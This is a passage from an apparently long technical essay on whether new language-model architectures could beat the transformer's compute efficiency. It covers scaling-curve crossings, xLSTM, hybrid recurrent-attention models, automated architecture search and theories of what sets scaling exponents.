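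The argument depends on a much weaker assumption for the changes after GPT-2, which Patel and Han tested. The newer recipes saved a factor of 3.7 in compute. If they also raised the largest workable training run by more than 3.7×, that increase was worth more than the saving. There is some evidence that recipes fail as conditions change. Patel and Han saw the GPT-3 recipe become unstable on one corpus, and Zhao and colleagues found that a modification that worked at 1.2 billion parameters failed at 3 billion. But OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, without rotary positions, RMSNorm or SwiGLU. That is only about a tenth of the compute used for Reflection AI's Beam in 2026. Nobody has published a run of an old recipe at a current compute budget to find out where it fails.

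The historical evidence is also inconclusive. Ho and colleagues describe a sharp rise in training compute around 2018 and 2019, just after the transformer appeared, followed by a return to the earlier rate of growth. The transformer may have enabled larger runs, but the timing also fits a simpler explanation, that good results persuaded companies to spend more.

Even if the claim about usable compute is right, architecture is only part of the reason. Patel and Han's own list includes FlashAttention, which leaves the architecture unchanged, and better starting values for the parameters, which belong to the training recipe. Gundlach and colleagues add methods for splitting a model across many chips. The optimizer that tolerates large batches is also separate from the architecture. Compute also influences algorithmic progress. Josephson reports that the largest algorithmic advances took a lot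 of compute to develop and validate.

### Recent overall rates

Estimates of algorithmic progress for the last few years are higher than the roughly 3× a year in Ho and colleagues' 2024 study. These estimates measure all improvements together, so they can't show whether architecture's role has shrunk.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. They then assumed that

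capability = k·ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of everything else. To estimate k, they looked at three families of models, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, in which Meta had trained several sizes with one recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

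The range is wide, from 1× to 50× a year, mostly because k is uncertain. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and progress of 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and progress of 20× a year. The 2024 study was just as sensitive to the slope of its curve.

This equation has no separate term for architecture. A better architecture, cleaner text, a new optimizer and training in reasoning would all raise b. The equation also uses the same k for every method, so it can't represent an architecture that scales better than its predecessor. Ho, Denain and colleagues call this the most crucial shortcoming of the estimate and say they lacked the data to test it. The three Llama families used to set the slope are all transformers, so the result doesn't show how much language models gained from the move from LSTMs to transformers.

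Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, gets still higher rates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several capability levels, he fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median slope is 16× a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement of each level is about 60×. For the following year he expects about 20×, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 200×.

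Scher calls this catch-up progress because it measures how quickly developers learn to match an earlier result with less compute. It includes gains from post-training, and a developer who is catching up can learn from the stronger model's outputs. The trend lines are also fitted to few models. Epoch AI illustrates the problem with GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two points implies progress of 5^12, or 244 million×, a year. Epoch AI also warns that developers may tune models to do well on benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is.

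A share of one of these totals would mean little. If progress of 6× a year had held from 2019 to 2025, the total would be about 47,000×, and Patel and Han's 3.7× for model recipes would be 12 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. At 20× a year, the share would be 7 percent. The drop in share from 34 percent would come entirely from adding post-training, new kinds of data and larger scales to the total, none of which Patel and Han's recipes could have improved.

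## Why small experiments could miss a large gain

An architecture with a steeper scaling curve than the transformer's could do worse in every small experiment and still save a great deal of compute in the largest models. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility, and the curve they fitted to their Modern Transformer provides numbers for a worked example.

### Two curves that cross

Suppose the two architectures follow these curves:

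Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2·C^(−0.093)

Hypothetical architecture: L = 1.9 + 280·C^(−0.119)

The exponents differ by 0.026, as much as those measured for the transformer and the LSTM. The new architecture's larger coefficient puts it well behind at first. If it trains with compute C, a transformer needs G(C) times as much to match it, where

G(C) = (C/C*)^(0.119/0.093 − 1) ≈ (C/C*)^0.28

C* is the budget at which the curves cross, about 5 × 10^19 FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies G by about 1.9.

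| Budget (FLOP) | Transformer's loss | New architecture's loss | New architecture's efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 4.70 | 5.40 | 11× worse |
| 10^17 | 4.16 | 4.56 | 5.7× worse |
| 10^18 | 3.73 | 3.92 | 3× worse |
| 10^19 | 3.37 | 3.44 | 1.6× worse |
| 10^20 | 3.09 | 3.07 | 1.2× better |
| 10^21 | 2.86 | 2.79 | 2.3× better |
| 10^25 | 2.31 | 2.20 | 30× better |

A research group limited to 10^18 FLOP per run would find the new architecture's loss 0.2 nats higher than the transformer's and would probably drop the idea. At 10^20 FLOP, the new architecture leads by 0.02 nats. That lead is larger than the variation of about 0.005 nats that Narang and colleagues saw between repeated runs, but a slightly better learning rate for the transformer could reverse it. The lead becomes hard to dismiss only around 10^21 FLOP. Even at 10^25 FLOP, where the new architecture reduces the compute needed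 by a factor of 30, its loss is only 0.11 nats lower, about half its deficit at 10^18.

The group could detect the advantage much earlier by comparing slopes. With runs at 10^16, 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP, it would see the deficit shrink from 0.70 to 0.40 to 0.20 nats. The deficit would shrink somewhat even if the curves were parallel, because both losses approach the same floor of 1.9. The group therefore has to compare the percentage drop in each architecture's loss above that floor, which is 24 percent for the new architecture and 19 percent for the transformer with each tenfold increase in compute. By extending the two lines, the group could predict the crossing before paying for a run at that scale.

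The prediction is sensitive to error in the exponent. If the true value were 0.109 and the new architecture were still 3× worse at 10^18 FLOP, the curves would cross at about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, and the gain at 10^25 would be only 5×. At 0.129, the gain would be about 170×. Gundlach and colleagues report margins of error of at most 0.001 on their own exponents, which would narrow the range to between 25× and 36×. But those margins reflect only the scatter of points around the fitted line, and the researchers expect larger errors from tuning, the choice of irreducible loss and the data.

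A large gain would still leave signs in small experiments. If the curves crossed at 10^22 FLOP and the gain at 10^25 were 30×, the new architecture's exponent would have to be about 0.139, and it would be about 90× worse than the transformer at 10^18. Nobody would adopt it on that result, but even a crude series of small runs would show its disadvantage shrinking threefold with each tenfold increase in compute. A slightly better exponent is harder to detect, but it also produces a smaller gain. With an exponent of 0.099, an architecture that was 3× worse at 10^18 would not catch up until after 10^25.

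### The transformer's early lead

Small experiments underestimated how much compute the transformer would eventually save, but they still showed that it was better than the LSTM. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer's gain was already 7.9× at about 10^15 FLOP. If their fitted curves held with even less compute, the LSTM would lead only below about 10^13 FLOP. Google's researchers trained the first transformers on an eight-chip machine that could perform more operations than that in a second.

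Speech is the exception, because a group that tested only small speech models would have kept the LSTM, which Droppo and Elibol found better at that scale. Sanderson and colleagues claim the same for small models in general and attribute it to the overhead of attention, but Gundlach and colleagues' measurements contradict this for text.

Sanderson and colleagues' own experiments include an apparent crossing. Sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones, ended with a higher loss than the baseline in their smaller model (3.886 against 3.799) but a lower loss in the larger one (3.418 against 3.542). The larger model had only about twice as many parameters and trained for the same number of steps. A swing of 0.2 nats over such a small change in scale is too abrupt to come from a difference in scaling exponents, and with only one run of each, it is more likely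 due to tuning or chance.

Correcting Kaplan's compute allocation is a better example of a gain that small experiments could miss, although it is not an architectural change. The saving shrinks to almost nothing by 10^19 FLOP and grows only after that, so anyone who extended the trend from small runs would have expected it to stay negligible. Extrapolating a fitted slope can therefore be misleading when the underlying relationship isn't a simple power law.

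### What past innovations cost to develop

If large gains usually appeared only at large scale, developing them should have taken a lot of compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute researchers used to develop 36 pre-training innovations behind the leading open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the training compute of every model in the paper that introduced it, including the ablations, and recorded the speed of the hardware where the paper gave it.

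| Innovation | Year | Compute for the paper's experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| SwiGLU | 2020 | 5.6 × 10^20 |
| Rotary positions | 2021 | 9.6 × 10^19 |
| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | 1.9 × 10^21 |
| DeepSeek's mixture of experts | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek's compressed form of attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 |

The amount of compute used to develop an innovation is a poor guide to its value. All the experiments in the transformer paper together used less than a third of the compute that went into training one rival, Google's GNMT. Eight Nvidia H100 chips, running at 40 percent of their rated speed, could now repeat them in about three and a half hours. Developing RMSNorm took more than three times as much compute as those experiments, and it saved about 9 percent in Gundlach and colleagues' tests.

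Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training, mostly because they do the same mathematics more efficiently. The compute used to develop the rest grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38). Barnett estimates that researchers could still have developed about half of the innovations under a legal cap on compute, set at either the amount used to train GPT-2 or the capacity of eight H100s. But if the growth continues, the typical innovation that requires training will take 10^24 FLOP by 2028.

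These numbers measure the compute researchers used, which may be more than they needed. Barnett found that groups with more hardware used more compute in their papers, and he expects that researchers with less would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. The numbers may also understate the compute needed, because he counts neither failed experiments nor later work that confirmed an innovation at scale, and he has no data on the closed laboratories.

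The catalogue's main weakness as evidence about hidden gains is that it contains only successes. If researchers can find only gains that show up in small tests, every success will seem to need little compute to find, however many gains that require large experiments remain undiscovered. The catalogue does show that the largest known architectural gain needed no large experiment.

That fits poorly with Josephson's argument that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The argument is more plausible for validation than for development. A group in 2017 could see that the transformer was better, but it could not measure a gain of hundreds of times without training much larger models. His best-documented example, multi-query attention, made text generation faster but saved almost no training compute. In its inventor's tests, it cut the time the decoder took per token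 from 46 to 3.8 microseconds. It attracted little interest in 2019 because memory wasn't a serious problem for small models, and became valuable when models grew.

Tillman, writing for Forethought, is more hopeful about the same kind of innovation. He argues that if an algorithm's advantage grows with compute, larger experiments make it easier to recognize, because its lead over a carefully tuned rival is no longer narrow. He imagines that nobody had invented the transformer before 2026. Even a badly built one would then beat an LSTM by perhaps 100× instead of 1,000×, and its discoverers would need little skill to notice. The same applies to the hypothetical architecture. An implementation that wasted nine tenths of its compute would lose its 1.2× lead at 10^20 FLOP, but at 10^25 FLOP it would still be 3× better than the transformer.

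On this view, each increase in compute makes a new set of algorithms useful. Tillman notes that this makes past progress a weaker guide to the future, since the algorithms that become useful at 10^27 or 10^32 FLOP may be more or less powerful than earlier ones. But more compute reveals a better architecture only if someone uses it to train that architecture. If developers train only transformers at the largest scales, a better alternative could remain undiscovered however much compute grows.

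### Comparing a new design with a tuned one

Experiments usually compare a new architecture with transformers whose settings thousands of researchers have refined. The 3× disadvantage in the example corresponds to a loss about 0.2 nats too high at 10^18 FLOP, and a bad choice of settings can easily raise the loss by that much. Dropout alone had raised the loss of Gundlach and colleagues' small LSTM by 0.6 nats.

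Poor tuning can also distort the slope. With each tenfold increase in compute, the hypothetical architecture's loss above the floor falls by about 6 percent relative to the transformer's. If its settings became less suitable as it grew, and this raised that loss by the same proportion each time, its curve would run parallel to the transformer's and the data would not show its better exponent. Conversely, settings that hurt small models more than large ones make a curve look steeper than it would be with good tuning.

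Research on optimizers shows how tuning can overturn a settled belief. Researchers had reported that plain gradient descent (SGD) could not train transformer language models, and had explained why Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, could. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) looked for settings in which SGD would work. They trained a transformer of 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens with batches of 64, 256 and 1,024 passages. For both optimizers, they tuned the learning rate and the momentum, which carries part of each earlier adjustment into the next one.

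SGD matched Adam with 64 passages per batch but fell far behind with 1,024. The total amount of text was fixed, so the larger batches left only a sixteenth as many steps. Further experiments showed that SGD mainly needs more steps, and it closed much of the gap when training ran longer. With very small batches, it did slightly better than Adam in models of 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

SGD is still not a practical replacement for Adam, because realistic training needs large batches, and Srećković and colleagues describe SGD as highly inefficient there. Gundlach and colleagues used the recommended momentum and still measured a 1.67× disadvantage for SGD. Adam may also have been at a slight disadvantage in the smallest batches, because Srećković and colleagues never varied the setting that controls how long the size of past gradients affects its updates. Still, much of SGD's apparent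 weakness came from testing it in conditions that suited Adam.

A new architecture faces the same risk when researchers train it with a recipe developed for transformers. Gundlach and colleagues point out that Adam helps transformers, while most of the best LSTMs used plain SGD or RMSProp. Even with equal tuning effort, a comparison may still be unfair if researchers search around values chosen for transformers. The optimizer example doesn't show that neglected methods conceal large gains, since better settings only brought SGD roughly level with Adam.

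### The influence of chips

Hardware can put a new architecture at a disadvantage before anyone tunes it. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available chips and software, rather than because it is the best idea. Hooker's main example is deep learning. Researchers had the main algorithms by 1989, but ordinary processors were badly suited to multiplying large matrices. Deep networks gained wide acceptance only decades later, after researchers began to train them on graphics chips. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognize cats. A year later, another team did the same with two cores and four graphics chips.

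Hooker argues that specialized AI chips make unusual ideas more expensive to pursue. By her figures, a new generation of chips costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so designers build for models that already have customers. Capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on AI accelerators. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to transformers, warning that hardware optimized for them could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage over several steps.

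Compute-equivalent gain does not reflect this handicap because it counts operations, whereas researchers pay for chip time. If the hypothetical architecture used 5 percent of a chip's capacity and a transformer used 40 percent, each operation would take eight times as much chip time. The new architecture would still need fewer operations above 5 × 10^19 FLOP, but it would save chip time only above about 9 × 10^22 FLOP. Its developers could also run only an eighth as many operations in experiments for the same money, which would leave it less well tuned.

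No one knows how much this has held back alternatives to the transformer. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her argument applies less to architectures built mostly from matrix multiplications, because AI chips do those well even when the network isn't a transformer.

### Fitting curves before a large run

The usual reply is that developers don't judge ideas from one small run. Josephson reports that Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could improve itself, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few organizations can afford the largest runs. Josephson answers that leading laboratories now consider an experiment on dozens or hundreds of H100s small. Such an experiment is beyond most independent researchers, and it may be large enough to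 reveal an advantage that grows with compute.

Barnett's figures support the claim that laboratories have enough compute for such tests. Meta used 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP on the scaling-law experiments for Llama 3, enough for 66 runs of 10^21 FLOP each. At that scale, the hypothetical architecture would be 2.3× better than a transformer. Eight H100s at 40 percent of their rated speed could finish one such run in less than four days, so a university group could now reach a crossing at 5 × 10^19 FLOP too.

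However, those experiments served to plan a model's size and training data, which is easier than comparing architectures. A laboratory usually fits a careful curve for a new architecture only after someone finds the idea promising. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Retesting the ideas that did well in small experiments in larger models catches those failures, but the ideas that did poorly don't get retested.

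The rule for accepting a change can also cause a lab to miss a large gain. Reflection AI, for example, adopts only changes that save compute consistently across its series of test models. At 20 tokens per parameter, that series covers roughly 10^19 to 4 × 10^21 FLOP. Over that range, the hypothetical architecture would go from about 1.5× worse than the transformer to 3.5× better. It would fail a strict test of consistency, even though its improvement with scale would be a reason to continue.

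If a group already plans to test an idea with 10^18 FLOP, it can check the trend by adding runs at 10^17 and 10^16 FLOP, which takes only 11 percent more compute. Tuning an unfamiliar architecture well at all three sizes takes much more compute, but without that tuning, the trend could reflect the training settings instead of the architecture.

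## What searches have found and how much room is left

Several research groups have trained alternatives to the transformer at a series of sizes and compared their scaling curves with the transformer's. The best published gains are between 1.5× and 2× in training compute, and no alternative has a clearly steeper curve.

### Ten architectures in 2022

In an early and unusually broad comparison, *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues at Google trained over 100 models of ten architectures on the same web text. For each architecture, they fitted a line to performance against compute, so a higher slope means faster improvement with scale. The ordinary transformer had the highest slope, 0.54. A version with gated feed-forward networks had a slope of 0.49, and the Performer, which replaces attention with an approximation that needs less compute, had a slope of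 0.25. Some alternatives beat the transformer at particular sizes, but they improved less with each increase in compute.

These slopes don't convert into compute-equivalent gains, and they may be unfair to some designs. Every model trained for the same number of steps with the same optimizer. The Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, had a slope of 0.23, but Tay and colleagues warn that they scaled it poorly. Tian's team later found that the gain from mixture of experts grows with compute, so the low slope was probably a result of how Tay's team scaled the model. Poor scaling could also have lowered the slopes of other designs on the list.

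### Recurrent networks that train in parallel

Newer recurrent networks compute their gates from the current token alone, without needing the previous step's output as an LSTM does. This lets a chip process long stretches of text at once during training, though the network's memory still has a fixed size. One example is xLSTM, from a group that includes Sepp Hochreiter, co-inventor of the LSTM.

That group's *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025), the largest scaling study of xLSTM, compared it with a transformer of the Llama 2 design in 672 training runs, with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters. The xLSTM models had a lower loss at every compute budget, so xLSTM is more efficient to train as well as to run.

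Most of the xLSTM's advantage seems to come from needing less computation than a transformer of the same size. When both types of model were the best size for their compute budget, an xLSTM and a transformer with the same number of parameters had about the same loss. The passages were 8,192 tokens long, and at that length attention takes up a substantial part of a transformer's computation. An xLSTM doesn't use attention, so the same compute budget can train a larger model. The advantage grew with passage length and would presumably be small on the 128-token passages that Gundlach's team used.

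The curves show no sign that xLSTM's gain grows with compute. Fitted without a floor, at 22 tokens per parameter, the exponent was 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.050 for the transformer. If these exponents are exact, the gain shrinks by about 13 percent with each tenfold increase in compute. The training recipe came from earlier work on xLSTM and may have favoured xLSTM, although the transformers' best sizes followed almost the same trend as in another group's measurements.

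Gundlach's LSTM had a much flatter curve than the transformer, but xLSTM's curve is nearly as steep as the transformer's, so recurrence alone doesn't make a network scale poorly. xLSTM does share part of the transformer's design, since it alternates its recurrent layers with feed-forward networks.

### Attention and recurrence together

Recurrent layers are good at tracking things that change over the course of a text, such as the value of a variable in a program, while attention is better at retrieving an exact detail from much earlier in the text. Developers including Nvidia, Alibaba and Moonshot have therefore built hybrids with both kinds of layer. Few of these models can be compared with an otherwise identical transformer, so it is hard to tell how much the hybrid design contributed.

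Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, provide one. They took Olmo 3, a transformer from Ai2 with about 7 billion parameters, and replaced three quarters of its attention layers with a recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet. The memory of this layer is a matrix S, which changes with each token:

S_new = g·S_old·(I − 2b·kkᵀ) + v·kᵀ

Here k and v are the token's key and value, I is the identity matrix, and g and b are numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the token. The layer multiplies its whole memory by g, changes what it stored under the key k, and adds the new value there. When b is above one half, the old entry changes sign, which lets the layer represent something like a switch that each new token may flip.

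The hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35 percent fewer tokens, a gain of about 1.5×. It matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49 percent fewer tokens, a gain of about 2×. The full run used roughly 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, 1.5× is about 6 percent of the 1,300× gain that Gundlach's curves give for the transformer at 2023 compute budgets.

The comparison is close but not perfect, because Merrill and colleagues also made small changes to the model's shape and training settings, and the attention layers they replaced covered only a window of recent tokens. After pre-training, the hybrid did better on mathematics benchmarks but worse on code, where it caught up only after a further stage of training on selected text.

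| Work | Alternative | Transformer baseline | Largest budget | Result in training | Result when running the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay and colleagues | nine or more designs | early transformer with small updates | models of up to 40 billion parameters | lower slopes than the transformer | – |
| Beck and colleagues | xLSTM | Llama 2 design | 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP | lower loss at equal compute | 30–50% less delay before the first token of an answer, for a text of 16,000 tokens |
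| Merrill and colleagues | hybrid, 3 recurrent layers to 1 attention layer | Olmo 3 | about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.5× on loss, 2× on MMLU | about 15 times less memory in each replaced layer |

Merrill and colleagues also trained transformers, hybrids and purely recurrent models at seven sizes up to 1 billion parameters, and fitted the Chinchilla formula to each type. The exponents were statistically indistinguishable. When the researchers gave all three types the same exponents, the one robust difference was in the coefficient B, which governs how much text a model needs. It was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. With an exponent of 0.22, that difference saves a factor of

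(94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8

in text, slightly more than the large run achieved.

Merrill and colleagues project that the hybrid's saving in text will grow from 1.3× for models of 1 billion parameters to 1.9× at 70 billion, and that its saving in compute will grow as well. The growth in compute savings must come from the hybrid's lower fitted irreducible loss, because its loss above that floor falls slightly more slowly with compute than the transformer's (the exponents are 0.111 and 0.115 when fitted separately). But they find no clear evidence that the floors differ. At 10^22 FLOP, they predict that the hybrid's loss will be 0.04 nats lower than the transformer's, with a 95% interval that includes zero.

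### Architectures designed by AI systems

Researchers were automating the search for architectures well before language models could write code. The Evolved Transformer, one of the designs that Tay and colleagues tested, came from such a search. Its loss was slightly lower than the ordinary transformer's at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47) but higher at the largest (1.55 against 1.49), even though it used more compute at that size. According to *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope* (2022), image networks from automated searches have had similar trouble scaling.

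Newer systems write the code for a design, so they aren't limited to a list of parts. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built one called ASI-ARCH, described in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. Its language models propose an architecture, program it, train it and use the results to plan the next attempt. The system ran 1,773 experiments with models of 20 million parameters. It then tested about 150 of the most promising designs at 340 million parameters, and five in a final test at 1.3 billion.

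The best of the five averaged 52.0 percent on 14 benchmarks. DeltaNet, an older relative of the layer in Olmo Hybrid, averaged 51.0 percent, and Mamba2, another recurrent design by human researchers, averaged 51.4 percent. The main comparison includes no ordinary transformer. The final runs used about 10^20 FLOP each, so they are weak evidence about large models.

ASI-ARCH was also poorly suited to finding a very large gain. A design had to beat DeltaNet at 20 million parameters to advance, which excluded designs that help only at larger scale. The scoring formula flattened large improvements so that no single measure would dominate the score. An automatic monitor stopped any run that was more than twice as slow as the baseline, or whose loss was abnormally low. Such a low loss usually means that a bug has let the model see the token it should predict, but a design as far ahead of DeltaNet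 as the transformer was of the LSTM might also have triggered this rule.

*Language Modeling by Language Models* (2025) describes another system that looks for improvements on the standard transformer. In *AutoResearch-RL* (2026), an AI agent repeatedly edits nanochat's training code on a single graphics processor, and the reported results beat those of human experts. The paper includes a proof that the search converges on the best result, but only among the configurations it can reach. Neither project has yet provided evidence of a large gain at high compute.

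### Whether the text fixes the exponent

These modest results would be expected if the training data, not the architecture, determines the scaling exponent. Yasaman Bahri and colleagues (2024) offer one version of this theory, in which a network learns by filling in the gaps between examples. If the data vary in d independent directions, the typical gap between D examples shrinks as D^(−1/d). The exponent then depends on d, a property of the data, and is smaller when d is larger.

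Eric Michaud and colleagues (2023) instead treat text prediction as a huge number of separate tasks, such as closing a bracket or recalling a capital city, each of which a model either has or hasn't learned. Merrill and colleagues adapt this picture for their hybrid. Some tasks come up far more often than others, and the kth most common has a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+z)), where z depends on the text.

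Suppose a model has learned the n most common tasks. The loss it could still remove comes from all the rarer ones, and adds up to something proportional to n^(−z). If each task takes a fixed number of parameters, n grows in proportion to N, and the loss above the floor falls as N^(−z). If the model must see T examples of a task to learn it, D tokens are enough for every task with a frequency above T/D. That makes n proportional to (D/T)^(1/(1+z)), and the loss falls as D^(−z/(1+z)). With the best split between parameters and text, the exponent for compute is

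z/(2 + z)

A better architecture may need fewer parameters or fewer examples for each task, but the exponent doesn't depend on either number. Gundlach's team measured an exponent of 0.093 for the Modern Transformer, which corresponds to a z of about 0.2.

If architecture can't change the exponent, any gain is the same at every scale, so a second transformer-sized gain would show up even in tiny models. A constant gain of 1,000× would cut their loss above the floor almost in half. At 10^17 FLOP, it would lower the Modern Transformer's loss from about 4.2 to 3.1, which a student with one graphics card would notice. Large gains could stay hidden only if architecture does affect the exponent.

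The main evidence that it does is the gap between the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured on the same text, 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. The theory can accommodate this gap only with an extra assumption. If rarer tasks are also harder for an LSTM, so that the number of examples it needs grows as k^δ, the compute exponent becomes z/(2 + z + δ). To get 0.067, δ would have to be about 0.86, which means that a task ten times further down the list takes about seven times as many examples. This might be true of tasks that depend on distant text, but nobody has checked.

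Merrill and colleagues leave this possibility out. In their version, an architecture cannot naturally represent some tasks, and the model can only approximate them using more resources. They assume that these tasks are equally likely at every rank, which leads to their prediction that architecture does not change the exponent. The prediction's agreement with their experiments is therefore less impressive than it looks.

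Their explanation for the hybrid's advantage is also uncertain. They show that hybrids can solve some problems that neither transformers nor recurrent networks can solve alone. But part of the proof depends on an unproven conjecture, according to *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026). In tests on one such problem, removing the hybrid's ability to reverse stored entries made it fail, but the same change hardly affected how well hybrids learned ordinary text. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that the gain may come from something other than the wider range of solvable problems.

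The measured exponents don't fit the theory especially well either. The theory predicts that if loss falls with parameters to the power z, it falls with text to the power z/(1+z). For Merrill and colleagues' transformer, the measured z of 0.25 gives a predicted exponent for text of 0.20, close to the measured 0.21. For their purely recurrent model, the predicted exponent is 0.15, but the measured value is 0.23. The margins of error are wide, and Merrill and colleagues caution against relying on the theory for exact numbers.

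Perhaps the training text sets the best scaling exponent that any architecture can reach, and weak architectures fall short of it. This would explain why the LSTM and most of the designs in Google's 2022 study scaled worse than the transformer, while xLSTM and the hybrids scale about equally well. If so, the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM came from removing a bottleneck, a gain that can't be repeated. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from few architectures, most of which borrow heavily from the transformer. One well-tested architecture with a clearly higher exponent would refute the hypothesis.

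### How much room is left

The fitted curves have a loss floor of 1.9, which limits how much any architecture can improve predictions. At 10^25 FLOP, the Modern Transformer's loss would be about 2.31, or 0.41 nats above the floor. A further 1,300× gain in compute efficiency at that budget would have to remove about half of that gap. The formula doesn't limit efficiency itself, however, and would allow an architecture to reach 2.31 with a millionth of the compute.

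People are often cited as proof that far more efficient learning is possible. The organizers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest for models trained on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Reflection AI trained Beam on very roughly 17 trillion words, about 170,000 times as many.

Children learn from fewer words than models do, but they may not use less compute. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10^15 operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, with plausible values from 10^13 to 10^17. Thirteen years is about 4 × 10^8 seconds, so at his central figure a 13-year-old's brain has performed the equivalent of 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Beam used about eight times as much. At the ends of Carlsmith's range, Beam used 800 times as much compute as the brain or one-twelfth as much.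 Human learning is therefore much stronger evidence that models could learn from less text than it is that they could learn with less compute.

The comparison has other problems:

- Children also see, touch and ask questions, and none of this counts as words.
- Evolution shaped the brain before birth, and the calculation leaves out whatever that contributed.
- A teenager and a language model learn different things. Beam's training text covers far more subjects than any person could study, while teenagers can do many things that text alone doesn't teach.
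- People are poor at the task by which researchers measure these gains. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models predict the next token better than people do.

Even if the brain is far more efficient, its architecture may not be the reason. The difference could come from how it adjusts its connections, which would count as a training recipe, or from children's ability to choose what to learn next, which is closer to data.

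Forethought's Tillman argues that more compute makes new algorithms useful, and he uses the brain as an example. He observes that the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do many calculations that other primates can't. This seems to be a better argument for scale than for new architectures, since the basic design, as he describes it, hardly changed.

### Would someone have found it already?

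An architecture that greatly improved on the transformer would be worth a lot of money, so the fact that nothing has replaced the transformer in nine years is some evidence that such an architecture isn't easy to find.

The strength of this evidence depends on how hard people have looked. The largest run in the table above used less than a tenth of Beam's compute. A leading developer can afford tests of this size. The Olmo Hybrid run would take about 175,000 hours on a single Nvidia H100 at 40 percent of its rated speed, which would cost around $350,000 at $2 an hour. Academic groups can rarely afford that, and companies have reasons to be cautious with much larger runs. Tay and colleagues advised against staking an expensive run on a design that drastically changes attention, and suggested that this risk might explain why the leading models of the time were so conventional.

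The history of recurrent networks also weakens the argument. Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM in 1997, and it led language modelling for years before the transformer. A recurrent network that could scale about as well as a transformer was possible in principle all that time, but xLSTM appeared only in 2024. If Gundlach's extrapolation is right, xLSTM's advantage over the old LSTM at large compute budgets is at least as big as the transformer's. Many capable researchers had worked on recurrent networks without finding xLSTM, but they had far less compute, and its advantage would have been much smaller at their scale.

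Companies may also have found gains that they keep secret. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls that every leading AI company regularly discovers compute multipliers. He said companies often find small ones of about 1.2×, sometimes medium ones of about 2×, and every once in a while very large ones of about 10×. He did not list them or say how many were architectural, and he also counted better use of hardware. He is well placed to know, but outsiders can't check his claim.

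Whether his largest multipliers rival the transformer depends on the estimate of the transformer's gain. Ho and colleagues put it at 9.6×, which a 10× multiplier would roughly match. Gundlach's estimate is 1,300×. A 10× multiplier is about a third of that on a logarithmic scale, so matching the transformer would take three such discoveries, ten medium ones or about 40 small ones, assuming their gains multiply.

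An efficiency gain of hundreds of times would be hard to hide, because its owner could match competitors with a tiny fraction of their compute. Outsiders' estimates of the differences between companies are much smaller. Epoch AI's example of GPT-5 and Grok 4, which perform similarly, implies a factor of about 5 from all causes, including data and post-training. One pair of models is weak evidence, and a company might hold back its best methods or use them to get ahead instead of to save money. But a factor of 5 leaves room for several of Amodei's medium-sized multipliers and little room for an undisclosed architecture as important as the transformer.
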